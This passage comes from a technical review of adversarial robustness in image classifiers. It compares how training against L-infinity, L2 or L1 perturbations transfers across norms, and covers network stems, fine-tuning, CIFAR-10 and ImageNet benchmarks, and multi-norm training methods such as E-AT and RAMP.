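| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 31.7% | 20.8% | 4.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 33.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
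| ViT-S | Convolutional | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Under the basic recipe, replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by half a point in L-infinity, but by 11 points in L2 and 10 in L1. The isotropic network gained 19 points in L2, which took it from close to the ResNet-50s to level with the transformer, so attention is not necessary for good transfer to L2. Testing only in L-infinity would have missed most of the stem's effect.

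Singh and colleagues do not establish why the stem matters so much, but their trials with ConvNeXt-T show that overlap between filters is not enough on its own. Replacing the 4 × 4 patches with overlapping 7 × 7 filters barely changed L2 accuracy, from 38.1% to 38.4%. Stems with two layers that each halve the image reached 38.8% when the first layer had 7 × 7 filters, 44.2% with 5 × 5 and 47.8% with 3 × 3. But these stems started from random weights, unlike the rest of the network. When Singh and colleagues first trained the 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 versions fully on unaltered images, the difference between them became negligible.

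Small filters are not always better either. In ViT-S, a stem of two 7 × 7 layers reached 46.2% in L2 and 32.3% in L1, compared with 46.3% and 27.0% for the usual four layers of 3 × 3 filters. The advantage of convolutional stems also shrinks or reverses in some larger networks. It was only 1.5 points in L2 for ConvNeXt-B, which is three times the size of ConvNeXt-T. In the similarly large ViT-B, the convolutional stem lowered L1 accuracy from 33.1% to 31.2%.

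The stem alone probably cannot explain the ResNets' lower L2 robustness. A standard ResNet-50 starts with overlapping 7 × 7 filters, not patches, and ConvNeXt-T with the stem closest to that design still had 38.8% accuracy against L2 attacks, about twice that of the ResNet-50s.

### The training recipe

The training recipe can change transfer as much as the stem does, and its effect depends on the stem. Starting ConvNeXt-T from a network trained on unaltered images raised its L2 accuracy to 42.4% with either stem, up from 28.9% with a patch stem and 40.2% with a convolutional one. Adding heavy augmentation then lowered the patch version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional version to 47.8%, although both gained about five points in L-infinity accuracy. The starting points were not quite equivalent, because the patch version used published weights and Singh and colleagues had to train the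 convolutional one themselves.

Robust accuracy also varies between networks of the same design from different groups. Three L-infinity-trained ViT-S networks with patch stems have 32.2%, 37.5% and 41.4% accuracy under L2 attack, and the one with the highest L2 accuracy has the lowest L-infinity accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T has 45.3% accuracy under L2 attack, seven points more than Singh and colleagues' patch-stem version, but its L-infinity accuracy is four points lower.

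The ResNets in Singh and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, do poorly in L2 under every training recipe. Two ResNet-50s, a wider ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, from three groups, have L2 robust accuracies between 18.2% and 25.6%. Bai and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because they trained both a ResNet-50 and a transformer for 100 epochs against a one-step attack. The ResNet-50 has 35.5% robust accuracy in L-infinity and the transformer 36.6%, but the transformer is 23 points higher in L2.

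This makes architecture the better explanation for the gap between that ResNet and that transformer, but the training recipe may also contribute. Bai and colleagues had to increase the augmentation gradually to keep their transformers from failing in training, so the two recipes may not have been identical. Singh and colleagues did not train a ResNet with their recipe. A ResNet might also gain a good deal from a better starting point, which alone added 13 to 17 points in L2 to two convolutional networks with patch stems.

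### Large vision and vision-language encoders

The largest L-infinity-trained networks with results in all three norms come from Wang and colleagues. Their biggest transformer, ViT-g, has about a billion weights and trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack is 71.0% in L-infinity, 70.4% in L2 and 46.7% in L1, at budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75 respectively. Model size, data and length of training grew together, so the result doesn't show which helped in the other norms. The last stage of training used 336 × 336 images. If the tests also used that size, the L2 and L1 budgets were milder than for the smaller networks.

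Work from 2025 on vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a common space, is less informative on this question. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several of these encoders on ImageNet with L-infinity attacks at 4/255. They tested whether attacking a reference image could change which of two other images the encoder rated as more similar to it. They used an L2 attack with a budget of 3 to represent attacks not seen in training.

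| Encoder | Fine-tuning method | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | FARE | 65.4% | 52.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 74.9% | 72.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | FARE | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | FARE | 72.2% | 73.2% |

TeCoA trains the encoder to keep the correct ImageNet label under attack, while FARE trains it to keep its representations close to the original encoder's. With the larger CLIP encoder, the two methods differed by 9.5 points under L-infinity attack and 20 points under L2 attack. The original encoders scored at most 1.3% under either attack, so L-infinity training did give them L2 robustness on this task. These percentages are not comparable with accuracy over 1,000 classes, and the retained share can't be calculated without an L2-trained encoder to compare against.

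*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports less favourable results for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker prepares a single perturbation in advance and adds it to any image. CLIP encoders adversarially trained in L-infinity at 2/255 resisted such perturbations in L-infinity but remained vulnerable to L2 perturbations and to patches. The paper suggests that this is because the encoders were trained only in L-infinity. That is plausible, but the comparison also depends on how strong each attack is.

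In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a large CLIP-style encoder against L-infinity attacks from the start instead of fine-tuning an existing one. It kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for the best fine-tuned encoder in their comparison. They report robustness only against L-infinity attacks, the norm used in training.

### From L-infinity to L2 on three datasets

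Croce and Hein's fine-tuning paper also includes MNIST, so it reports this direction of transfer on all three datasets. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of an image's values that an L2 attacker can change while using the full budget and staying inside the L-infinity training ball.

| Dataset and network | L-infinity-trained, in L2 | L2-trained, in L2 | Retained share | Guaranteed share of L2 budget | Smallest spread |
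|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 8.4% | 70.7% | 12% | 15% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.7% | 68.7% | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 40.5% | 44% | 0.8% | 11% |

Neither geometric column predicts the retained share. On both measures, MNIST should be the easiest case, but it has the worst transfer. This may be because L-infinity training produces threshold filters on MNIST, but none of these experiments changed only the pixel values.

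Image size, the number of classes, the amount of training data, both budgets and the training recipe all change at once between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues use a ResNet-50 for both datasets, but versions for small images usually leave out the early layers that downsample the image, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that such layers can matter a great deal.

The ImageNet experiments isolate the effect of the stem, and largely that of the training recipe, with the dataset, image size and budgets fixed. They also isolate the effect of test image size on networks already trained, but not the effects of the number of classes or the image content. The ImageNet-100 grid kept the image size and the ResNet-50 and cut the classes to 100, but its targeted attacks and randomly drawn training budgets prevent a direct comparison. Training one architecture in L-infinity and in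 L2 on ImageNet photographs reduced to several sizes, with budgets scaled to match, would separate the effect of image size from the other differences.

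## Whether more robust models also gain under other norms

On ImageNet, changing the stem could improve L2 accuracy far more than L-infinity accuracy. Much of the work on CIFAR-10 has aimed at a higher score in a single norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public rankings for L-infinity and L2, but none for L1. A higher score in one of these rankings reflects a general gain in robustness only if accuracy under the other norms rises too.

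### Eight published CIFAR-10 networks

In their fine-tuning paper, Croce and Hein collected networks that other groups had trained at 8/255 in L-infinity or at 0.5 in L2. They chose mostly top-ranked networks, excluded those trained on generated images, and tested the chosen networks in all three norms on 1,000 images. The table gives robust accuracy before fine-tuning. WRN stands for WideResNet, and the numbers after it give depth and width.

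| Network | Extra images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained in L-infinity** | | | | |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ResNet-50 | No | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | No | 56.6% | 63.7% | 8.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Yes | 59.1% | 65.7% | 8.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Yes | 62.9% | 67.2% | 10.8% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | Yes | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
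| **Trained in L2** | | | | |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ResNet-50 | No | 29.7% | 70.3% | 27.0% |
| Augustin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Yes | 37.7% | 73.4% | 31.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | Yes | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |

Dividing the gain in each other norm by the gain in the trained norm, from the first network in each series to the last, gives these rates:

| Trained norm | Gain in that norm | Gains elsewhere | Gain elsewhere per point |
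|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 14.7 points | L2: 7.5; L1: 3.1 | L2: 0.51; L1: 0.21 |
| L2 | 11.4 points | L-infinity: 13.4; L1: 7.6 | L-infinity: 1.18; L1: 0.67 |

Gains in L-infinity accuracy therefore came with gains about half as large in L2 and very small gains in L1. Union accuracy equals L1 accuracy for all five L-infinity-trained networks, so a 14.7-point gain in L-infinity accuracy came with a gain of only 3.1 points against an attacker who can choose the norm. The L2-trained networks gained 9.4 points in union accuracy, from 23.0% to 32.4%.

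The rates depend on how much each norm's robust accuracy can still rise. An L2-trained network that starts at 70% in L2 and 30% in L-infinity can gain at most 30 points in L2 but 70 in L-infinity. Measuring the percentage drop in failures accounts for this. In the L-infinity series, failures fell by 30% in L-infinity, 18% in L2 and 3% in L1. In the L2 series, they fell by 38% in L2, 19% in L-infinity and 10% in L1. By this measure, gains in L2 no longer carry over to L-infinity better than the reverse, but they still carry over to L1 better than gains in L-infinity do.

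The retained share from L-infinity to L2 did not improve either. It was 84% for Engstrom and colleagues' pair of ResNet-50s and 82% for Gowal and colleagues' pair of WRN-70-16s. From L2 to L-infinity, it rose from 58% to 66%.

### Size, data and training method

Network size, extra images and training method all vary along both series, so the rates can't be attributed to any one of them. The last step of the L-infinity series comes closest to isolating size, because both networks are from Gowal and colleagues and both used extra images. The larger network scored 2.7 points higher in L-infinity, 0.3 lower in L2 and 2.7 lower in L1. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the L2 figures and 0.9 for the L1 figures, so the L2 difference is negligible and the L1 difference is suggestive at best.

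Croce and Hein's own networks show a different pattern. In addition to the ResNet-18s in the full transfer table, they trained larger WRN-28-10s in each norm, without extra images. The next table gives the change in robust accuracy, in points, from ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | +3.9 | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| L2 | +8.6 | +2.2 | +10.8 |
| L1 | +8.6 | +0.2 | +2.1 |

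The L2-trained and L1-trained networks gained far more in L-infinity than in their own norm. Croce and Hein also switched to the TRADES loss and a shorter training schedule for the larger networks, so these differ from the smaller ones in more than size. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

Two networks with about the same accuracy in the trained norm can evidently differ considerably in other norms. The L2-trained WRN-28-10 has 70.9% accuracy in L2, about the same as Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 and far below Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16. Yet its L1 accuracy, 36.1%, is nine points above the ResNet-50's and slightly above the WRN-70-16's. The L-infinity-trained WRN-28-10 has only 52.0% accuracy in L-infinity, but its 9.1% in L1 is higher than that of the network with 65.6% in L-infinity.

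### Correlations across hundreds of models

Eight networks are too few to say how reliable the link between norms is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, studied 706 models, of which 691 had trained against an Lp attack. They tested each of these at a larger budget in the same norm and at one budget in another norm:

| Dataset | Models | Trained at | Larger budget | Other norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
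| CIFAR-10 | 396 | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 12/255 | L2, 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 239 | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 56 | L-infinity, 4/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 |

They trained 519 of the 706 models themselves and took the other 187 from RobustBench and other published work. Their own models cover 20 architectures but only four related training methods, with varied batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. Before the main analysis, they removed models whose clean and robust accuracies added up to less than 110 points, which left 557.

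For each test, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy from its accuracy under the threat model used in training. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, exceeded 0.7 in every case. The correlation was stronger between two budgets in the same norm than between two different norms.

A high R² means that the ranking largely carries over, but the gains can still differ in size. Across Croce and Hein's five L-infinity-trained networks, a line predicting L2 accuracy from L-infinity accuracy has an R² of 0.91, although L2 accuracy rises by only about half a point for each point of L-infinity accuracy. The same fit for L1 accuracy has an R² of 0.54. Li and colleagues did not test L1, the norm in which L-infinity training does worst.

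The strength of the correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. When Li and colleagues raised the threshold to remove more of the weaker models, the correlation between L-infinity and L2 accuracy weakened among the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models. They suggest this happened because the published models, which make up more of the remaining sample, use more varied training methods. The variety of architectures among the models they trained themselves seemed to matter less. A narrower range of accuracies also tends to lower R² by itself. Among L2-trained models, removing weak ones strengthened most of the correlations, because the published models and the ones they trained themselves had followed different trend lines.

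Ranking the best models by L-infinity accuracy is therefore a less reliable guide to their L2 accuracy than the full sample implies, and it can fail altogether across very different training methods. Li and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50s, one trained on attacks that combine colour changes with Lp perturbations and the other on attacks limited by a measure of perceived visual change. At 8/255 in L-infinity, the first kept 41.9% accuracy and the second 30.4%. Li and colleagues give only the average for the other two Lp tests, 12/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, which was 18.3% for the first model and 36.6% for the second.

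These averages are enough to compare the two networks in L2. The first network's L2 accuracy cannot exceed twice its average, or 36.6%. The second network's accuracy at 12/255 can hardly exceed its 30.4% at 8/255, so its L2 accuracy must be at least 42.8%. The second network was therefore at least six points better in L2, despite being 11.5 points worse in L-infinity.

All these tests used MM5, an attack about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack. On published models, its results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. Li and colleagues describe this comparison with AutoAttack only for the norm used in training, so a few models with masked gradients in the other norm could still distort the correlation.

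### Twenty budgets per norm

*MultiRobustBench* covers fewer models but many more budgets, and it includes L1. On CIFAR-10, its budgets increase in even steps up to 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.5 in L2 and 30 in L1. The Lp tests use two gradient attacks from AutoAttack but not its gradient-free attack.

The main score, the competitiveness ratio, is close to 100 times an average retained share. The specialists are ResNet-18s trained on each attack at each budget. The score gives more weight than UAR to large budgets, where even the specialists do poorly.

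Of the 16 models on the leaderboard, a network trained on all three norms with extra images scored highest, at 67.8. Rebuffi and colleagues' L2-trained WRN-28-10 came second with 65.4, ahead of four other networks trained on all three norms. Their L-infinity-trained network of the same architecture came seventh. This agrees with Croce and Hein's series, in which robustness from L2 training carried over better to other norms, but only 60 of the 180 attacks used to compute the score are Lp attacks. The others include colour changes and small spatial shifts.

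A separate experiment varied only network size, using ResNets of 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers with three training runs each. The two smaller networks had higher competitiveness ratios than the two larger ones, whether training used L-infinity or L2 attacks. The paper attributes this to larger networks overfitting to the training attack. These scores again combine Lp attacks with others, and the L-infinity and L2 tests used only ten steps of PGD.

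The paper reports each norm separately for another set of ResNets, which were trained on attacks limited by perceived visual change, so all three Lp norms were new to them. The smaller networks did better in each norm, judged by the lowest ratio at any of the 20 budgets. This result and the last step in Croce and Hein's L-infinity series are some evidence that extra size mainly helps against the attack used in training. That is hard to reconcile with the large gains of the WRN-28-10s, unless those gains came mostly from the change of loss and schedule.

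### Models trained on generated images

The strongest CIFAR-10 models since 2021 have trained on large numbers of images from generative models. Li and colleagues' results include four L-infinity-trained WRN-70-16s that differ in their extra data and partly in their training method. The last column gives each network's average accuracy against six attacks it had not trained on. Two are the Lp tests described above, and the other four are not limited by an Lp norm.

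| Network | Extra images | L-infinity, 8/255 | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 57.2% | 29.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Real | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | Generated | 66.2% | 33.7% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | Generated | 70.7% | 35.8% |

Real and generated images gave nearly the same result in both columns. For each point gained in L-infinity, the average over the other attacks rose by 0.47 points from the network without extra images to the first one with generated images, and by 0.48 points from there to the 2023 network. Progress against the other attacks has thus remained about half as large as progress in L-infinity. However, the trend in L2 could differ from the average, which includes no L1 attack.

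For L2-trained networks, the source of the images may matter more. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one WRN-70-16 on generated images and another on extra images from a different source. The network trained on generated images was less accurate in L2 (80.4% against 82.4%) but more accurate on average over six other attacks (34.6% against 31.7%). Those six are 8/255 in L-infinity, 1 in L2, and the same four attacks outside the Lp norms.

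*MultiRobustBench* makes a more controlled comparison, between ResNet-18 models trained with and without a million generated images. Adding the images raised the average competitiveness ratio of models trained in either L-infinity or L2. When the training attacks were instead limited by perceived visual change, the images raised the lowest ratio in each of L-infinity, L2 and L1, but lowered it for colour changes and spatial shifts. More data can therefore improve robustness in norms that were not used in training.

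It is less clear how much this helps L-infinity-trained networks in L1. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, which include newer models, L-infinity-trained networks still did far worse in L1 than L2-trained ones.

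## Moving robustness from one norm to another by short fine-tuning

Even a large network trained against L-infinity attacks with extra images has little L1 robustness, but it can gain it quickly. In their fine-tuning paper, Croce and Hein started with Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which was then one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in L-infinity. They trained it for three more epochs (passes through the training set) using only L1 attacks. Its accuracy under L1 attacks rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, while its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell from 65.6% to 33.9%.

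### Three epochs on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein fine-tuned with ten-step Auto-PGD attacks at the usual budgets. For networks originally trained on extra images, half of each batch came from a set of 500,000 extra images, so three epochs used at most 150,000 of them. Fine-tuning a network as large as the WRN-70-16 still takes more than eight hours. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

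| Starting network | Fine-tuned on | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, L-infinity-trained | – | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| | L2 | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| | L1 | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| WRN-70-16, L2-trained | – | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| | L-infinity | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| | L1 | 92.8% | 29.2% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
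| ResNet-18, L1-trained | – | 87.1% | 22.0% | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| | L-infinity | 82.7% | 44.2% | 66.6% | 25.4% |
| | L2 | 88.0% | 31.0% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

Fine-tuning on L2 worked best. It brought the L-infinity-trained WRN-70-16 to within two points of the L2-trained one, and the L1-trained ResNet-18 slightly above the 68.7% average of ResNet-18s trained on L2 from scratch. Fine-tuning on L-infinity left the L2-trained WRN-70-16 seven points short of its L-infinity-trained counterpart, and the ResNet-18 about four points short. The fine-tuned WRN-70-16 reached 70.2% on L1, but there was no WRN-70-16 trained on L1 from scratch to compare it with. The best earlier L1 result was 60.3%, from a much smaller ResNet-18 trained without extra images.

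Fine-tuning on one norm mostly replaces the old robustness instead of adding to it. After L1 fine-tuning, the network first trained on L-infinity had about half as much accuracy in L-infinity as in L1, the same ratio as in a WRN-28-10 trained on L1 from scratch. But some of the original robustness can survive. The ResNet-18 that moved from L1 to L-infinity kept 25.4% accuracy in L1, compared with 6.3% for ResNet-18s trained only on L-infinity. Croce and Hein did not test whether longer training would remove the remaining L1 robustness.

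### One epoch on ImageNet

On ImageNet, a single epoch of fine-tuning changed robustness substantially. The next table shows the effect of L1 fine-tuning at a budget of 255, with the usual ImageNet budgets for the other norms.

| Network | Original training | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | L-infinity | 41.7% → 25.2% | 45.3% → 47.1% | 2.7% → 33.9% |
| DeiT-S | L-infinity | 35.6% → 23.9% | 40.1% → 42.9% | 3.1% → 30.1% |
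| ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 29.8% → 18.0% | 17.7% → 37.6% | 0.0% → 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 25.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 37.1% | 14.0% → 28.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the two ResNet-50s, both from Engstrom and colleagues, differed by 23 points in L2 accuracy and 14 points in L1 accuracy. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the same attacks, they were within about a point of each other in all three norms. The L2 accuracy of the L-infinity-trained model more than doubled, even though it was not trained on L2 attacks.

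Robustness also moved from L2 to L-infinity. One epoch of L-infinity training raised the L2-trained ResNet-50's L-infinity accuracy from 25.0% to 31.5%, slightly above the 29.8% of a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity throughout. The fine-tuned model's L2 accuracy barely fell, but its L1 accuracy dropped from 14.0% to 7.5%.

### What the speed of fine-tuning suggests

One explanation is that networks trained on different norms learn many of the same features, and fine-tuning mainly changes how the network uses them. A network's accuracy in the new norm before fine-tuning would then be a poor predictor of how quickly it could become robust there. Consistent with this, the two WRN-70-16s started with 8.1% and 34.6% accuracy in L1 and ended with 70.2% and 68.9%.

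Networks without prior adversarial training end up much less robust after the same amount of fine-tuning. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an undefended ResNet-18 and an L-infinity-trained one, this time on a mixture of L1 and L-infinity attacks. After three epochs, the undefended network had 38.5% accuracy against L1 attacks, while the L-infinity-trained one had risen from only 7.7% to 48.0%. Union accuracy was 29.8% for the undefended network and 41.2% for the L-infinity-trained one. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.4% to 66.6% for the undefended network, but only from 83.7% to 82.3% for the L-infinity-trained one.

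After 15 epochs of fine-tuning, the undefended network reached a union accuracy of 40.0%, close to what the L-infinity-trained network had reached after three. L-infinity training therefore helps a network gain L1 robustness faster, but this advantage shrinks with more fine-tuning. Croce and Hein did not fine-tune the undefended network on a single norm, so the comparison with the single-norm results is indirect.

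The head start may come from features that the norms share, or from the L-infinity-trained network's 80 epochs of adversarial training, which could make further adversarial training easier. A ResNet-50 first trained on attacks limited by perceived visual change, instead of an Lp norm, reached a union accuracy of 42.3% after three epochs on the same mixture. This compares with 43.4% for an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 and 41.7% for an L2-trained one. Initial training therefore doesn't have to use an Lp norm to help with Lp robustness, but either shared features or easier training could explain this result.

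This evidence is all accuracies, which don't measure how much the features inside a network changed. A more direct test would be to freeze the early layers and fine-tune only the last few. If L1 accuracy still rose sharply, the features needed for L1 robustness must already have been present. The large loss of L-infinity accuracy also suggests that the two kinds of robustness partly conflict, even if they rely on some of the same features.

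### Why L1 and L-infinity training can cover L2

The convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls explains, at least for linear classifiers, why training on those two norms can also give L2 robustness. The dual norms lead to the same radius and show where it comes from. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w and labels an image correctly with margin m. It withstands L-infinity attacks up to ε∞ if ε∞ · ‖w‖₁ is at most m, and L1 attacks up to ε₁ if ε₁ · ‖w‖∞ is at most m. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so

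‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖₁ ≤ (m/ε₁) · (m/ε∞).

An L2 attack with a budget of √(ε₁ · ε∞) therefore lowers the margin by at most m. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, that budget is 0.6136.

The exact radius is very slightly larger. The linear classifier most vulnerable to L2 attacks has as many weights as possible at the maximum size, m/ε₁. The L-infinity condition leaves room for ε₁/ε∞ = 382.5 of them, which means 382 weights at full size and one at half size. The fractional part, α, is 0.5, and the radius is

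ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²) = 12 / √(382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 12 / √382.25 ≈ 0.614.

Croce and Hein print 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.614. Either value is above the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

The hull argument relies on a flat decision boundary, because a curved one could pass between the two balls. The nearest gap is at the perturbation that changes one value by 8/255 and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the other 3,071 values. This perturbation has an L2 length of 0.218, barely more than the 0.217 that the L1 ball covers alone. Croce and Hein point out in their work on provable robustness that the distance to this gap shrinks as images get larger, whereas the radius for the hull does not depend on image size.

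ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave like a linear classifier within each of many small regions. The argument is exact for such a network only if the whole hull lies in one region. Croce and Hein therefore trained small networks with a penalty that pushes the borders of these regions, and the decision boundary, away from the training images in L1 and L-infinity distance. They could then prove that 35.4% of CIFAR-10 test images were robust in all three norms, at budgets of 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.1 in L2 and 2 in L1. With each of the ten other training methods they tested, they could prove this for no more than 2% of images. However, their network misclassified 47% of unaltered images.

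### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein turned the hull argument into a training method called extreme-norm adversarial training, or E-AT. For each batch of images, it runs either an L1 attack or an L-infinity attack, so it costs about as much as training on one norm. It chooses L1 with probability

e₁ / (e₁ + e∞),

where e₁ and e∞ are the network's recent error rates under the two attacks. For example, Gowal and colleagues' L-infinity-trained WRN-70-16 has test error rates of 91.9% in L1 and 34.4% in L-infinity. With the same error rates in training, E-AT would start by using L1 attacks for about 73% of batches.

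The older methods use all three norms:

- MAX is Tramèr and Boneh's training on the worst of the three attacks, which takes a separate attack in each norm.
- MSD, from Maini and colleagues, runs one attack but tries an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 step each time, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The three steps share a gradient, so MSD is cheaper than MAX.
- SAT, from Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

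### Tests of the predicted L2 robustness

E-AT produced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 described earlier, which kept 66.4% accuracy against L2 attacks without training on them. MAX and MSD, which include L2 attacks in training, reached 66.0% and 65.9%, though both rarely used their L2 option.

However, this is a weak test of the hull argument because training on L1 alone already gives 64.9% in L2. ImageNet is a better test. The hull there contains an L2 ball of radius 2, equal to the test budget. One epoch of E-AT raised the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 17.7% to 41.1% in L2. This is almost the same as one epoch of L2 training (41.5%) and 3.5 points more than one epoch of L1 training.

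The argument gives no reason to expect L2 robustness beyond the hull. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at two other sets of budgets, and in both the L2 budget is larger than the hull's radius. The same is true of Croce and Hein's L2 budget for MNIST. The table compares E-AT with a method that includes L2 attacks.

| Dataset | L-infinity and L1 budgets | Hull radius in L2 | L2 budget | L2 accuracy, E-AT | L2 accuracy with L2 attacks in training |
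|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 and 12 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 66.4% | 66.0% (MAX) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 12 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 64.1% | 63.6% (MAX) |
| MNIST | 0.3 and 10 | 1.74 | 2 | 56.4% | 65.7% (SAT) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 and 12 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 25.5% | 35.7% (MAX) |

E-AT does clearly worse than MAX in the last two rows, as expected from the argument. But it does as well as MAX in the second row, even though the L2 budget is more than 1.5 times the hull's radius, probably because L1 training at 12 carries over well to L2 at 0.5 by itself. The hull's radius is therefore a useful guide to when L2 attacks are unnecessary in training, but a deep network trained without them can still be robust to L2 attacks beyond that radius.

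On MNIST, Croce and Hein also raised the training budgets to 0.33 in L-infinity and 14 in L1, which increases the hull's radius to about 2.16. Five epochs of E-AT at these budgets gave an L2-trained network an average union accuracy of 56.2%, while its L2 accuracy fell by about five points, to 65.9%. Training from scratch gave worse union accuracy at the larger budgets than at the usual ones, so enlarging the hull helps only if the network can still learn the harder task.

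### The price of covering all three norms

The next table compares ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. The first row gives the accuracy of the network trained for each norm. Training times are for one epoch on the same type of GPU.

| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in each norm | 84.0–88.9% | 48.1% | 68.7% | 59.5% | – | 151–195 s |
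| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 s |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 s |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 s |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 s |

No network trained on a single norm has a union accuracy above 22.1%, and all four methods reach roughly twice that. A network that matched every specialist could reach at most 48.1%, the L-infinity specialist's accuracy, and MAX comes within about four points of that. Most of MAX's shortfall is in L1, where it is 11 points below the specialist. E-AT's shortfall is more even, at five points in L-infinity and 6.5 in L1, and E-AT takes about a third as long as MAX.

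Fine-tuning makes this computationally feasible for large networks. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' L-infinity-trained WRN-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%. The network kept 54.3% robust accuracy in L-infinity, 20 points more than after L1 fine-tuning, but reached only 58.3% in L1. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S from 2.7% to 26.7%.

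Jiang and Singh found that a single epoch of E-AT or L1 training removed a substantial part of the L-infinity robustness of a network trained against L-infinity attacks. Their method, RAMP, trains on whichever of the L1 and L-infinity attacks raises the loss more. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack, it adds a penalty that grows as the network's predictions under the two attacks differ more. RAMP also mixes in part of the weight updates from training on unaltered images, but only in layers where those updates point in a similar direction to the adversarial ones.

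For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at the usual budgets, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across five runs. Its lead over MAX, which reached 44.0%, is no larger than that standard deviation. A weaker penalty lowered RAMP's union accuracy to 44.0% but improved accuracy on unaltered images.

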